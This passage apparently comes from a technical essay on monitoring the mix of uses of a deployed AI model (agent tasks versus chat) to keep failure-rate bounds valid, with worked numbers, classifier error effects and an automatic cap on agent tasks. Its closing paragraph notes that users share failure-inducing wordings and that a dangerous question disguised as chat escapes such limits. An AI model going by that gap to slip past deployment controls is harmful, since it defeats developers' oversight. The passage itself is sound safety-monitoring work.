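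The method would need two changes for a language model. First, it adds new counts to all the old ones, which makes the estimate slow to react. Suppose the imaginary assistant has a log of 100 million uses with an agent-task share of 0.0001, and in the next ten million uses the share jumps to 0.001. The combined log gives a share of 0.00018 and a total failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, when the current rate is about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶. Using only recent weeks, or discounting old ones, avoids this but makes the estimate noisier. Second, as Haensel and colleagues acknowledge, the method gives unforeseen situations a share of zero, so they add nothing to the estimated risk until a car has encountered one. An upper limit on the share of unseen categories, such as three divided by the number of logged uses, would be safer.

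Tracking each type of use as a share of the total can reveal a problem long before counting failures does. Suppose a developer correctly classifies a random sample of 100,000 uses each week and investigates whenever at least 18 are agent tasks. If the expected number stayed at the usual ten, a false alarm would occur about once in 70 weeks. If the share of agent tasks doubled, the developer would have a 70% chance of noticing in the first week, but failures would rise only from about 1.3 to 2.3 a week. Even if the developer heard about every failure, they would need to count failures for about eleven weeks to get an equally reliable warning.

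Classifier mistakes make changes in the mix harder to detect. With the classifier from the previous section, which wrongly flags one ordinary use in a thousand, doubling the agent tasks would raise the number of flags by only 8%, and a slight increase in false alarms would have the same effect. A rise in flags is still easy to monitor and a good reason to have people label a fresh sample.

Outsiders can do a rough version of this check. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives regularly updated figures for broad topics in ChatGPT from July 2024 to September 2026. The figures leave out Codex and business accounts, and OpenAI says they probably underrepresent technical use. An auditor could use them to check a claim about everyday chat, but not one about long agent tasks.

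Recalculating the bound every week need not weaken it. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound holds for every mix at once, and so does a set of upper bounds on the category failure rates that are all valid together. The developer can therefore update the shares as often as necessary without increasing the chance of error in the failure rates. Only the errors in the newly measured shares accumulate. If the model or its standing instructions change, however, the old tests may no longer apply, and updating the shares can't correct for that.

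Monitoring always lags behind changes in the mix, which matters most when users look for failures. Someone who finds a wording that works can post it publicly, and thousands of people may try it before the next weekly check. The developer needs an automatic limit to handle changes that fast. If the imaginary assistant stops accepting new agent tasks once they reach 0.05% of use, the system enforces the upper limit chosen earlier for the plausible set, and the developer no longer has to rely on a guess about users. However, this turns away some legitimate customers. It also works only for categories that the software can recognise before the model starts, such as tasks that need permission to delete files. A dangerous question disguised as a harmless one would still count as chat.
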